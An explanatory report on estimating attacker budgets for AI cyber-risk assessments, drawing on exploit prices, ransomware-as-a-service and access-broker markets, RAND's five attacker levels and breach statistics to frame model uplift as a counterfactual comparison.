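# Using Exploit Prices and Cybercrime Service Fees to Estimate Attacker Budgets in AI Risk Assessment

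## What attackers buy, who sells it, and why AI evaluators need a budget

AI developers and government institutes test whether new models could help someone carry out a cyberattack. A test might show that a model can write an exploit (code that uses a software flaw to make a computer do something its owner never intended) or get through several steps of a simulated break-in. Whether such a result matters depends partly on what attackers can get without the model. Exploits, ransomware, logins to company networks and hackers' labour are all on sale. One way to judge a model is to assume an attacker has a certain budget, look up what that budget already buys, and ask what the model adds.

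Assessors can't easily tell from real attacks whether AI has made attackers more effective. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that most of the evidence comes from incident reports and threat intelligence, which rarely show whether a trend comes from AI or from something unrelated. Price data also has gaps, but it exists before a model comes out, so an assessor can use it without waiting for attacks to happen.

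### From a flaw to a finished attack

Much of the confusion about prices comes from using the word "bug" for several different products. *What Is a Bug Worth?* (Ellis, 2026) distinguishes the defect, a working exploit for it, the full exploit chain, and the resulting access, each with its own buyers and price. A complete operation, including the people to run it, is a fifth product.

A flaw is useful to an attacker only with a way to exploit it. Software makers pay for reports of flaws so they can fix them, while attackers care about who else knows. A zero-day is a flaw, or an exploit for it, that the software's maker does not yet know about. An n-day is a publicly disclosed flaw that attackers can still use against systems whose owners have not installed the fix. The UK government's *The Pall Mall Process* (2025), an international declaration on commercial hacking tools, instead distinguishes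 the two by whether the maker has issued a patch.

A zero-day works against everyone who runs the software, and its buyer may be the only person who has it. An n-day has neither advantage. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in *Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem* (2023) that an exploit usually circulates on criminal forums within a week of a critical patch. But n-days can stay useful for months. About a tenth of the Microsoft Exchange mail servers in the NCSC's figures still lacked a fix four months after Microsoft released it.

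Turning a flaw into an exploit takes skilled work that may fail. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, list the ways this happens: a team can search for months without finding a suitable flaw, find one that gives no useful control over the program, or build an exploit that the target's defences block. They also discuss an Anthropic experiment in which several hundred attempts to exploit flaws in the Firefox browser produced two crude exploits. Both worked only in a test environment without some of the browser's security features, and Firefox's other layers of defence would have contained them.

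Because of those layers, attackers need an exploit chain, which is several exploits run in sequence to take full control of a device. For example, a browser exploit might be followed by an escape from the sandbox, the walled-off area in which the browser runs. Chains have been getting longer. Ellis, drawing on a 2019 talk by the researcher Mark Dowd, counts roughly five components for full control of an iPhone in 2015 and roughly ten by 2019. Every component can break when the phone's maker ships an update, so a government that buys a chain also pays for someone to keep repairing it. Ellis estimates that, on well-defended devices, the repairs cost more than the original discovery and development within 12 to 18 months.

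The price of access to a breached network, by contrast, depends much more on who the victim is than on how hard the break-in was. A criminal who wants to deploy ransomware does not care whether the way in was a stolen password, an n-day or a zero-day. Beyond access, a complete operation needs people to move through the network, servers to work from, and, for extortion, someone to negotiate and a way to launder the payment. The defunct ransomware group Conti paid most of its operators a salary plus commission.

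Pesoli and colleagues put the general point as a formula. The price of an outcome *o* is

*P<sub>o</sub> = f(U<sub>o</sub>, S<sub>o</sub>, X<sub>o</sub>, R<sub>o</sub>, A<sub>o</sub>)*

where *U* is its usefulness to the buyer, *S* its scarcity, *X* exclusivity and operational constraints, *R* legal and disclosure risk, and *A* the available substitutes. Production cost, which is what it costs to find a flaw and build a working exploit, does not appear. It limits how many exploits reach the market, but it does not fix what a buyer will pay. So if a model produces an exploit for a few dollars of computing, nobody can conclude that exploits now sell for a few dollars. Nor can anyone take the market price of a polished chain and declare that the model has made something worth that much.

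### Three markets, and who can shop in them

An exploit broker is a company that buys exploits from researchers and resells them, mostly to governments and their contractors. ForkLog's *The zero-day market* describes brokers turning what they buy into ready-to-use infection chains for intelligence, military and police customers. Spyware companies sell a related product, using one chain to serve many governments. SecurityWeek reported that spyware vendors accounted for 15 of the 42 attributed zero-days exploited in 2025, and state espionage groups for 12. Some of this trade is lawful. Infosecurity Magazine's *Pall Mall Process to Define Responsible Commercial Cyber Intrusion* quotes the NCSC as calling such capabilities an essential part of many countries' toolkits against serious crime.

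Buyers in this market need connections as well as money. According to Ellis, sellers at the top end vet customers by word of mouth within networks of people who already trust one another. A criminal gang with several million dollars may therefore find nobody willing to sell it an iPhone exploit chain.

Government-grade tools do sometimes leak, including to criminals, but attackers can't plan a budget around leaks. In 2025 the boss of a US defence contractor pleaded guilty to selling the firm's zero-days to a Russian broker. According to MeriTalk, the US Treasury later said the broker had acquired at least eight tools made exclusively for the US government and select allies, and had sold them to at least one unauthorised user. ForkLog describes an iPhone kit with 23 exploits that passed from an espionage group to hackers who planted it on fake cryptocurrency sites.

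The criminal market is much easier to enter. The NCSC breaks a ransomware attack into a series of functions, each of which a different criminal can perform and sell. Initial access brokers break into networks and sell the access to others. Many buy stolen passwords in bulk, test which ones work, find out which companies they belong to and how large those companies are, and resell the most promising at a markup. In ransomware-as-a-service, a group supplies ransomware and support to affiliates for a fee, a share of the ransom, or both. The affiliate usually breaks into the victim's network.

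These programs vary in how open they are. Europol's *IOCTA 2026* (2026), the EU police agency's annual cybercrime assessment, describes public programs that let almost anyone sign up, semi-closed ones that recruit skilled affiliates they trust, and closed groups that write their own malware and carry out their own attacks. Outsiders cannot buy into a closed group. State-linked actors also buy from the criminal market, and Europol treats them as another kind of customer. The market mostly does not supply zero-days. According to the NCSC, criminals have little need to develop them because so many devices go unpatched, although a few groups have used them.

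Hack-for-hire means paying a person or firm to break into a chosen target. The UK government's working definitions distinguish companies that provide hacking as a service, often including the infrastructure, from freelance hackers who use their own tools. States, private organisations and individuals all hire the freelancers. In 2023, The Record quoted an NCSC director warning that hackers for hire would make the threat less predictable by going after a wider range of targets.

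The word "chosen" matters in that definition because most ransomware criminals collect access in bulk and afterwards pick out the networks worth extorting. Someone who wants to extort any manufacturer can probably find one in an access broker's stock, but someone who wants a particular lawyer's emails will probably find nothing there and have to pay for a targeted job. The same sum can therefore be plenty for one goal and useless for another, which is easy to forget when an assessment describes its attacker only by a dollar figure.

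### One attacker with and without a model

An actor profile describes an attacker's skill, money, time and staff, and assessors use it to design an assessment. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) builds profiles from six attributes, including financial capacity. It distinguishes infrastructure, which the attacker already controls, from money, which the attacker can use to acquire more resources, including exploits, staff and outside services.

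One of Zhang's example profiles is a group of five criminals with an informal leader. They use commercially available exploit tools and rented servers, and they have between $50,000 and $1 million. They know little about their targets and want a payoff within a week.

Suppose the five want to extort any mid-sized company. Without AI, they can join a public ransomware program and buy access to a suitable network. This is their market baseline, meaning what an attacker with a given budget can already buy without AI. If a model writes them a working exploit for a flaw in office VPN equipment that became public last month, they gain very little, because such exploits are probably already circulating on the forums and bought access would do the same job. If the model instead finds and exploits a zero-day in the same equipment, they have something that is rarely for sale on the criminal market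 and that they could not have developed themselves in a week. The uplift is the difference between what they can do with the model and what they could do without it.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) takes its baseline from how often attacks happened in the past instead of from the market. Its data come mostly from before attackers widely adopted AI. What attackers did can differ greatly from what they could have afforded to do, which is what a market baseline describes. For example, a gang that could afford an expensive exploit will not buy one while stolen passwords keep working, so the exploit never appears in the attack data.

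A market baseline also goes out of date because sellers are beginning to offer AI. Europol already sees ransomware services adding AI features to attract affiliates, and the NCSC judges it highly likely that the spread of AI-enabled tools will give more state and non-state actors access to AI-enabled intrusion. Today's prices may already reflect changes that AI has made to the market.

### How the assumed budget sets the bar

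How much uplift a model provides depends on the attacker's budget. A model that turns public flaws into reliable exploits could help a beginner with a few hundred dollars a lot, but it adds little for Zhang's five criminals. Even the zero-day might add little for an intelligence agency that buys phone exploit chains, though the agency would presumably welcome the saving. The poorer the assumed attacker, the less the baseline contains, and the more AI capabilities count as uplift. An assessor who assumes a very poor attacker will therefore raise alarms about things that are already easy to buy, while one who assumes a very rich attacker will count almost no capability as new.

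*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) says that the difficulty of an evaluation must be clear, and ideally open to inspection, before it can inform decisions about risk. Developers tend not to specify which attackers an evaluation would be difficult for. Zhang collected every description of an attacker from the published safety policies of twelve AI developers, as of April 2026. Amazon's policy refers to a "moderately skilled actor". Microsoft's describes cyber attackers ranging from low-skilled to expert and well-resourced, but gives no figure for "well-resourced". Anthropic, Cohere, Naver and Nvidia describe no cyber attacker at all. RAND, a US research institute, attaches a budget to each of its five attacker levels, OC1 to OC5. Among the developers, only Magic, an AI coding company, names a sum in its description of a cyber attacker. Its attacker is a talented computer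 science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing.

Magic's undergraduate spends the million dollars on running the model, but could spend it on the criminal market instead, so a fair test would compare the two purchases. A larger budget buys more on the criminal market, which raises the baseline the model has to beat, but it also pays for running the model longer. Zhang cites work by the UK AI Security Institute which found that models succeed at more cyber tasks when testers let them use more computing, and which concluded that earlier tests with less computing had underestimated them. If an assessor lets a wealthy attacker buy freely on the criminal market but gives the model little computing, the estimated uplift will be too small.

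There are three main views on how far to trust this method. The first is that market prices are the right baseline, because a model adds little danger if it only gives attackers what they could already buy. The second is that prices are misleading, because advertised prices can be far from actual sale prices and many sellers turn away some buyers who can pay. The third is that evaluators should estimate how much AI lowers the cost of each attack instead of assuming a fixed budget, since cheaper attacks can mean many more of them even if no attacker gains a new ability.

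## The view that market prices set the right baseline

People who think market prices are the right baseline are wary of judging a model by its technical achievements, because the work that impresses a security expert may be work that anyone can pay for. A model that does in an hour what takes a skilled person a month is remarkable, but it adds very little for a criminal who could have paid that person to do the work.

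Assessments that describe attackers by their skill have the same problem. An assessor may test whether a model lets a novice do an expert's work by comparing a novice who has the model with one working alone. But a novice with money can pay for help, and prices show how much money it takes to make up for missing skill.

### Measuring security by the cost of breaking it

The basic idea comes from Stuart Schechter's *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (2002), which argued that software companies neglected security because buyers couldn't compare the security of different products. Schechter proposed that companies could advertise a system's cost to break, the lowest expected cost for anyone to find and exploit a vulnerability in it. Cryptographers already estimated something similar by pricing the cheapest equipment and the best known methods for cracking a cipher. In Schechter's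 example, a system that costs at least $1,000 to break is strong enough to protect $100 from a thief who is after money, provided the thief can't spread the cost over ten or more thefts.

Schechter suggested measuring the cost to break ordinary software by offering money for its flaws. *Bug Auctions* (Ozment, 2004) illustrates the scheme with two imaginary companies. The first offers $250 for each new security flaw in its own product and fixes every reported flaw. Once the reports stop, it can argue that breaking the product costs at least $250, since anyone able to find a flaw for less would have taken the reward. It then offers $100 for a flaw in its rival's product and soon receives one. A criminal could have bought that flaw for $100, so the cost to break the rival's product is at most $100.

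Schechter's *How to Buy Better Testing* (2002) described a full market for defect reports, in which the going price to find, demonstrate and report a defect measures quality. Financial Cryptography's *The Market Price of a Vulnerability* (2006) credited the phrase "market price of vulnerability" to Schechter's later thesis and applied the idea to a Windows flaw whose exploit had sold for $4,000.

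For an AI assessor, Schechter's upper bound is much more useful than the lower one. A completed sale shows that somebody could get an exploit for that sum. An unclaimed reward is much weaker evidence for the lower bound because, as Ozment pointed out, the company will never hear of a flaw if the finder prefers to exploit it or if criminals pay more than the reward. The reward also covers only flaws that the company doesn't yet know about, while many criminals get in through known flaws (n-days) that customers haven't patched.

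Sale prices suit the market-baseline view fairly well. To argue that a model adds little, an assessor has to show that attackers could already get the same thing for a certain sum, and a sale is good evidence of that. A high price or the absence of sales is weak evidence that a model adds a lot, because a poor attacker may still have a cheaper way in.

In Schechter's market, many testers compete, which pushes the price down towards the cost of finding a flaw. Real exploit markets have fewer sellers, so the price can stay far above the production cost. An attacker without the skill to write exploits has to pay that price, so it is the right figure for that attacker. A team that can write its own exploits pays only the production cost, so an assessor who uses the market price will underestimate what the team can do with its budget.

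The prices themselves may be unreliable. Anderson and Moore's 2006 review in *Science*, *The Economics of Information Security*, called the cost of finding a vulnerability a reasonable proxy for software security. It also noted that two firms were openly buying vulnerabilities but not publishing what they paid. In a December 2005 talk, *Vulnerability markets*, Rainer Böhme described the market as "neither structured nor liquid". With so few open trades, a single price may reflect one buyer's urgency more than the difficulty of the exploit.

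Böhme preferred a different kind of market, in which, as Anderson and Moore explain, traders would buy and sell contracts in pairs. One contract pays out if nobody finds a vulnerability in a program by a certain date, and the other pays out if somebody does. If each pays $100 and the second trades at $30, traders put the chance of someone finding a vulnerability by that date at roughly 30%. People could trade without having an exploit to sell, so many more of them could contribute to the price. AI risk assessors mostly have to rely on the scattered prices that Böhme wanted to improve on.

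### RAND's five levels of attacker

The best-known set of attacker budgets comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a study of how AI companies could stop thieves from copying a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model). The study's five operational capacity (OC) levels classify operations, so the same group can appear at more than one level. A capable gang might run an OC2 operation against a target it found by chance and an OC3 operation against one it badly wants. Each level includes all the capabilities of the levels below it.

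RAND defines the levels as follows, with each budget a maximum for one operation:

| Level | People | Time | Budget | What they start with | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with some limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access to the target | Hobbyist hackers; experienced hackers attacking completely at random |
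| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One person broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access | Individual professionals; capable groups on low-priority attacks |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, no access | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, well-resourced terrorist organisations |
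| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people with experience in hacking, human intelligence, physical operations and other fields | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, plus state resources such as legal cover and intercepted communications | Many leading state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of what is publicly known | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The handful of operations that the most capable states care about most |

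OC3 also includes insiders, such as a disgruntled senior researcher, who have far less money and expertise than a criminal syndicate but already have access. RAND grouped the two because defending against either takes a similar investment. That grouping is useful to a company planning its security but works less well as a market baseline, since an insider at OC3 may have far less than $1 million to spend.

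RAND set the levels in consultation with experts. For the study as a whole, it interviewed 32 people, including national security officials, industry security specialists and staff of AI companies. Its account of the method includes no calculation of the five budgets from market prices. They look like round numbers chosen to space the levels out, rising tenfold, then a hundredfold, then tenfold, then a hundredfold. RAND describes the levels as thresholds along a continuum.

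Costs did enter the study through experts' scores. RAND asked experts to score, from 1 to 5, how likely a single operation at each level was to carry out various kinds of attack, and told them to consider whether the attacker would go ahead given the cost and risk. The scores therefore reflected the experts' general sense of what things cost, but nobody added up the prices of the individual items an attacker would need.

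The RAND report gives a price range of $10,000 to $2.5 million for a single zero-day. The cheapest would use up an OC2 attacker's entire budget, while the most expensive exceeds an OC3 budget but is only a quarter of an OC4 budget. The report also mentions a phishing service that could get around multifactor authentication for $400 a month, which even an OC1 attacker could afford. Someone who favors market baselines would argue from this that a model able to write convincing phishing emails adds little for an amateur with $1,000.

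RAND does not specify whether the budgets have to cover wages, which greatly affects what an attacker can buy. If OC4's $10 million has to pay 100 specialists for a year, each gets $100,000 and nothing is left for exploits. If a government already pays their salaries, the whole sum is available and would buy four zero-days at RAND's top price.

Prices are a poor guide for states in any case. RAND warns against reasoning that "it costs $500,000 to buy or develop a Chrome exploit" when the attacker is a state, because states build up capabilities and use them many times, so one more operation costs much less than starting from nothing. Schechter made the same exception for a thief who can spread the cost over many thefts. States can also get zero-days without buying them. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, described two ways in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, *Sella Nevo on who's trying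 to steal frontier AI models*. China requires researchers to report the vulnerabilities they find to the government, and a sufficiently capable attacker at OC4 or OC5 can break into the channels that other people use to report vulnerabilities.

Both points mean that a state's baseline is higher than an estimate based on prices. If anything, this strengthens the argument that AI adds little for rich attackers. But it also means that an assessor can infer very little about what OC5 can do from knowing that it has $1 billion.

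RAND still uses the scale. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) reprinted the definitions unchanged in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, which is about protecting the techniques behind AI models rather than the weights. They asked experts how feasible 44 kinds of attack would be at each level, and set out five matching security levels. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes facilities built to Security Level 5, which is meant to withstand OC5. Other researchers have based AI risk models on the same levels.

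RAND uses its budget figures only for defence. A company wants to know roughly how strong its attackers are, and a threefold error in their budget probably won't change which defences it buys. An assessor who compares a budget with the price of an exploit needs more precision, because a factor of three can determine whether the attacker can afford the exploit. The dollar figures also stayed the same between 2024 and 2026, although what an attacker can get for $10,000 may well have changed.

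### The counterfactual test

With a budget and a price in hand, an assessor can apply a counterfactual test: a capability adds little for an actor who can already buy it. Let *B* be the attacker's budget, *M* the cheapest way of getting some result without AI, and *A* the cost of getting the same result with the model. The model gives this attacker a new ability only if

*A* ≤ *B* < *M*

If *B* is at least *M*, the attacker could have got the result without the model, and the model can save them at most *M* − *A*. If *B* is less than *A*, the attacker can't afford to use the model for this either. For *M* and *A* to be comparable, *M* has to include the cost of everything needed to turn a purchase into a result, such as the labour of adapting an exploit to the target's systems. *A* has to include the labour of running the model and checking its work.

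The test treats success as certain once the attacker has paid, but real attempts often fail. Suppose each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *q*. An attacker with budget *B* can make floor(*B*/*c*) attempts, where "floor" means rounding down, since nobody can make half an attempt. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *q*, and all of them fail with that probability multiplied by itself once for each attempt. The chance of at least one success is therefore

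1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>floor(*B*/*c*)</sup>

In an invented example, a bought exploit costs $80,000, including the work of integrating it, and succeeds half the time. An attempt with an AI model costs $10,000, including labour, and succeeds a quarter of the time.

| Budget | Attempts with bought exploits | Chance of success | Attempts with AI | Chance of success | Gain from AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
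| $10,000 | 0 | 0% | 1 | 25% | 25 points |
| $100,000 | 1 | 50% | 10 | 94% | 44 points |
| $1 million | 12 | Near 100% | 100 | Near 100% | Almost none |

Each attempt with the model is less likely to succeed than one with the bought exploit, but the model still gives the two poorer attackers a better chance of succeeding at least once because they can make more attempts. It barely changes that chance for the attacker with $1 million. This attacker does spend less per success, which people who hold the third view consider more important.

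The $10,000 and $1 million rows match RAND's OC2 and OC3 budgets. An assessor who tested only those two would find a gain of 25 points at the first and almost none at the second, and would miss that the gain is largest just below $80,000. An attacker with $79,000 can't buy the exploit but can pay for seven AI attempts, which give an 87% chance of success. With another $1,000 the attacker can buy the exploit, and the gain drops to 40 points. Real attackers can borrow or haggle, so the drop wouldn't be this sharp, but the example is a good reason to calculate uplift over a range of budgets instead of at one or two.

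RAND's levels limit an attacker's time as well as their budget. If each AI attempt takes two weeks of one person's work, someone working alone for six weeks can make only three attempts. Their chance of success is then at most 58%, whether the budget is $30,000 or $100,000.

A bigger worry is that the formula works only if the attempts are independent, meaning that a failure doesn't change the chance that the next attempt succeeds. Suppose the model succeeds a quarter of the time because it can handle one target in four and always fails against the rest. An attacker who spends $100,000 on ten attempts against the same target then has a 25% chance of success, the same as after one attempt, and would have done better to buy the exploit. A cost of $10,000 per attempt and a 25% success rate can therefore make the model look much better or much worse than the market, depending on why it fails.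 An evaluator can find out why by running the model many times against each of several targets and checking whether the successes are all on the same ones.

Bought exploits have this problem too. If one fails because the target runs a different version of the software, a second copy will also fail, so there is no point in paying another $80,000 for it. The twelve attempts in the bottom row need about twelve different exploits, and there may not be that many for sale. A failed attempt can also alert the defenders, which makes the attacker's next attempt less likely to succeed.

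The other assumption is that someone will sell to the attacker. If nobody will, or if the exploits turn out to be worthless, the chance of success with bought exploits is 0% at every budget. The model seemed to add almost nothing for the attacker with $1 million, but in this case nearly all of that attacker's chance of success would come from the model.

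## The view that market prices mislead about what attackers can get

Sceptics of the market baseline doubt that a budget and a list of prices are enough to work out what an attacker can do. A seller may cheat the buyer or refuse to sell. An attacker who gets a working exploit may lack the people or servers to use it. Many attackers never need to buy an exploit, because a stolen password works just as well. Some of these objections imply that attackers can do less than prices suggest, and others that they can do more.

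### Sellers who cheat

In the 2000s researchers collected criminal prices from IRC channels, open chat rooms where people advertised stolen card numbers, bank logins and phishing kits. Herley and Florêncio (2009), in *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver*, thought the prices made no sense. In one exchange, 40,000 accounts with a face value of $10 million were on offer for less than $500. A seller who couldn't empty the accounts alone could surely find a partner willing to do it for less than 99% of the proceeds. They explained the prices partly by the many "rippers" in the channels, who took the money and delivered nothing.

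They drew on George Akerlof's theory of the market for lemons, in which buyers can't tell good products from bad ones. Suppose items range evenly in quality from 0 to 1, and the owner of an item of quality *v* will sell it for anything above *v*. If buyers could see quality, they would pay up to 1.5*v*, so every item could sell. But when they can't, only items of quality below *p* are offered at any price *p*, because owners of better ones want more. The average quality is then *p*/2, so buyers will pay at most 1.5 × *p*/2 = 0.75*p*, which is less than the price. This is true at every price, so nothing sells.

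People still advertised on the channels, and Herley and Florêncio treated cheating as a tax on whatever trade remained. In their example, a card number costs $3.50 and a genuine one brings in $35 on average. If buyers insist on doubling their money and a fraction *r* of the cards come from rippers, then 35(1 − *r*) = 7, so *r* = 0.8. At that rate, an attacker needs five purchases on average to get one genuine item, and $10,000 buys $2,000 worth of genuine goods at advertised prices.

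The 80% estimate is very sensitive to its assumptions. The $35 comes from assuming that a stolen card is worth $350 and that banks stop 90% of the fraud. If banks stopped 98%, a card would bring in $7, and the same $3.50 price would fit a market with no cheats. None of the studies that Herley and Florêncio reviewed had observed a completed sale, so they had no way to measure the true rate of cheating. The channels also dealt mostly in card and account data, not exploits.

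The best reply to this view is evidence from a market that tries to keep cheats out. For *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation*, Allodi (2017) spent about six months building an identity on Russian hacking forums to get into this one, then examined its trade from 2010 to 2017. The administrators punish cheats, and most sellers use escrow, in which a third party holds the payment until the buyer has the goods. Sellers usually give the CVE number of the flaw an exploit targets, so buyers can look up the flaw in a public catalogue and see what the exploit should be able to do. The administrators also blocked someone from charging $3,000 for an exploit on the grounds that it was public, or soon would be.

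Allodi found 89 exploits on sale, in 38 packages priced from $100 to $8,000. Symantec, a security company, had recorded large-scale attacks on the flaws targeted by roughly 84% of these exploits. This doesn't prove that the goods worked, since the attackers may have got their exploits elsewhere. Allodi didn't buy any exploits to test, and left out sellers whom members had reported as cheats. But the exploits that members discussed most were more likely to turn up in attacks, and the expensive ones were less likely to. That pattern would be odd if the goods were mostly fake.

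Even in this market, the cheapest adverts look doubtful. Only four stand-alone packages drew no replies from potential buyers, and they were priced between $100 and $300, compared with an average of about $3,000. An assessor who takes the lowest advertised price as the cost of an exploit may therefore be using the price of a package that attracted no interest.

Allodi also provides little evidence about zero-days. A random sample of 50 posts contained one advert for a zero-day, with no sign that anyone bought it. RAND's OC2 attacker has only several weeks, so couldn't spend six months getting into the market, although the market had relaxed its admission checks by 2017.

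Herley and Florêncio argued that criminals with reliable partners would deal with them directly and leave the open market to newcomers and cheats. This seems to be happening in the trade in network access. *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026), by Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, reports that the median time between one group breaking into a network and a second group getting access fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Mandiant takes this as a sign that groups now arrange the handover in advance instead of advertising the access afterwards. If so, advertised prices are a poor guide to what established gangs pay, and the goods still on open sale may be those the gangs didn't want.

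### Sellers who turn buyers away

Sellers of the most valuable exploits vet their customers, as Ellis described, and have good commercial reasons to refuse criminals. Governments are repeat customers, and a gang that uses an exploit chain against thousands of people will probably get it noticed. The phone's maker then fixes the flaws, and every other customer's copy stops working.

However, vetting the first buyer doesn't control where the exploit goes next. The leaked iPhone kit that ForkLog described is called Coruna, and Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traces its spread. In February 2025, Google's researchers captured parts of it being used by a customer of a surveillance company. That summer, a suspected Russian espionage group was running it on hacked Ukrainian websites. By the end of the year, a criminal group operating from China had put it on many fake finance sites,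 where it searched visitors' iPhones for cryptocurrency wallets and bank details. Underhill (2026) indicates the scale in *Coruna iOS Exploit Kit Compromises Thousands of iPhones*.

By the time criminals used the kit, its exploits were n-days that worked only on iPhones that had not been updated for nearly two years. The newest software it works on dates from December 2023, and Apple fixed the flaw behind its newest browser exploit in January 2024. Judging by this case, vetting delays criminals more than it stops them, but the delay removes much of an exploit's value. Some value remains, since Google Threat Intelligence Group warns that the groups that obtained the kit can reuse its techniques with newly discovered flaws.

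Google's researchers don't know how the kit changed hands. They think its spread suggests an active second-hand market, but they give no price, and another gang with the same money might have found nothing to buy. Two weeks later, Google Threat Intelligence Group published a report on DarkSword, another iPhone exploit chain that, like Coruna, several groups had adopted. An assessor can reasonably assume that some criminals will have old phone exploits, but can't say how large a budget a criminal needs to get them.

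Criminals also get fresh zero-days. According to Computer Weekly (2026), Google could identify the first users of 42 zero-days from 2025, and criminals were the first to exploit nine of them. Some criminals may have developed their own and others may have bought them, but brokers' reluctance to sell to them evidently didn't stop them.

### An exploit is not an operation

More than 40 states have publicly set up some kind of military cyber command, but few seem to carry out disruptive attacks. *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought* (Smeets, 2022) summarises an explanation from the book *No Shortcuts*, which is that a command needs people, exploits, tools, infrastructure and an organisation to coordinate them. Smeets considers people the most important. Besides those who find flaws and write code, a command needs staff to test the tools, run the servers, choose targets and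 interpret the results, including specialists who know the target's country and culture.

Infrastructure is expensive too. The Russian group Fancy Bear spent more than $95,000 on the infrastructure it used against people involved in the 2016 US presidential election, which is over nine times what RAND's OC2 attacker has for an entire operation. Attackers also need somewhere to practise. Stuxnet, which many people attribute to the United States and Israel, sabotaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges. In Hear This Idea's *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons*, Smeets said that the attackers rebuilt part of the plant with centrifuges from Libya to test their code, and needed nuclear scientists to get it right.

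A criminal gang can do without much of this. It doesn't need lawyers to approve its targets or have to serve a foreign policy, and it can rent servers and ransomware from the suppliers that the NCSC described. It may even be able to disrupt physical infrastructure without engineers. When a ransomware group attacked Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel company, it hit the billing system and never reached the pipeline's controls. The company shut the pipeline down itself, partly because it could no longer bill customers and partly to stop the malware from spreading.

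The inactivity of military commands isn't very good evidence of difficulty either, because some of them face restrictions that criminals don't. In the same interview, Smeets said that some commands, such as those of Germany and the Netherlands, need a mandate from parliament and can't operate in peacetime, which also makes it harder to recruit and train good staff.

For an AI assessor, the important point is that an exploit written by a model needs the rest of the operation just as much as a bought one does. Let *K* be the cost of everything else. The counterfactual test from the previous section then becomes

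*A* + *K* ≤ *B* < *M* + *K*

In the earlier example, an attempt with the model cost $10,000 and a bought exploit cost $80,000, so the model gave attackers with at least $10,000 but less than $80,000 a new ability. If the rest of the operation costs $95,000, that range becomes at least $105,000 but less than $175,000. This still saves $70,000, but an attacker with $10,000, who seemed to gain from the model, cannot afford the operation either way.

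If the model can also do some of the other work, such as testing tools or analysing stolen files, it lowers *K*. The saving is then more than $70,000, and an evaluation that measures only exploit writing will understate it. Some items on Smeets's list are also impossible to buy quickly. A team that has worked together for years is hard to replace within the several weeks or months that RAND gives its OC2 and OC3 attackers.

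### Attackers who don't need a zero-day

Even intelligence agencies often do without zero-days. Smeets quotes Rob Joyce, then head of the US National Security Agency's hacking unit, as saying that persistence and focus will get an attacker into any large network without zero-days. If Joyce is right, few attackers have to pay zero-day prices.

Two large collections of recent incidents show how attackers get in. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 breaches, with data from almost a hundred organisations, and Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* covers the firm's own investigations in 2025. Both base their percentages only on cases in which investigators could tell how the attacker got in.

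| Way in | Verizon | Mandiant |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a software flaw | 31% | 32% |
| Phishing | 16% | 17% (11% by voice, 6% by email) |
| Stolen passwords and other credentials | 13% | 9% |
| Pretexting (inventing a situation to win someone's trust) | 6% | No separate figure |
| Another group's earlier break-in | No separate figure | 10% |

These figures support the sceptics less than they would have a few years ago. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that exploits have overtaken stolen credentials for the first time in the 19-year history of Verizon's report. Credentials and deception together still account for slightly more breaches than exploits do, at 35% against 31%. Attackers also use credentials after the initial break-in, and the software vendor Passwork cites a Verizon finding that they abused credentials at some stage in 39% of breaches.

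Most of the flaws that attackers exploit are already public. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, a report from the security firm VulnCheck, counted 495 flaws for which the first evidence of exploitation appeared in the first half of 2026. About 23% of them had evidence of exploitation on or before the day they entered the public catalogue. This is a looser test than being a zero-day, because the software's maker may have known about the flaw before it was catalogued. It gives roughly 256 flaws for 2025, whereas Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, counted 90 exploited zero-days that year.

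Garrity also reports that the number of newly exploited flaws was 1.4% of the number published in the same six months. Some of the 495 exploited flaws were published in earlier years, so this ratio isn't the chance that attackers will exploit a given flaw. The ratio has fallen from 2.7% in the second half of 2023, but not because attackers are exploiting fewer flaws. In the latest half-year, the number exploited rose by 10% while the number published rose by 45%. The ratio suggests that attackers need only a small fraction of the flaws that exist. It can't show how many attackers use zero-days, because it counts flaws rather than attacks, and a single flaw can let attackers into hundreds of networks.

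A few zero-days do a lot of damage, which is the strongest evidence against the sceptics. The three flaws that Mandiant saw attackers exploit most often in 2025 were in business server software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft, and all three were zero-days when the attacks began. At least four groups probably exploited the SAP flaw before the company released a fix, and six more did afterwards. Mandiant links the Oracle attacks to a suspected extortion group that stole companies' documents and demanded payment.

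VulnCheck (2026) found that 56.4% of the 2025 flaws associated with ransomware first came to light through zero-day exploitation, though the first attackers to exploit them may not have been ransomware gangs. In 2023, the NCSC judged that criminals have little need to develop zero-days. That may still be true of most criminals, but it looks out of date for the most capable extortion groups.

Supporters of the market baseline can accept most of the sceptics' point about passwords and known flaws. *M* is the cost of the cheapest way to get a result, so if a stolen password would be enough, its price is the one to use. It is a mistake to treat the price of a zero-day as the price of breaking in, because a known flaw will often be enough against an ordinary company. Verizon found that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that the US government lists as known to be under attack,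 and that the median time for a full fix was 43 days.

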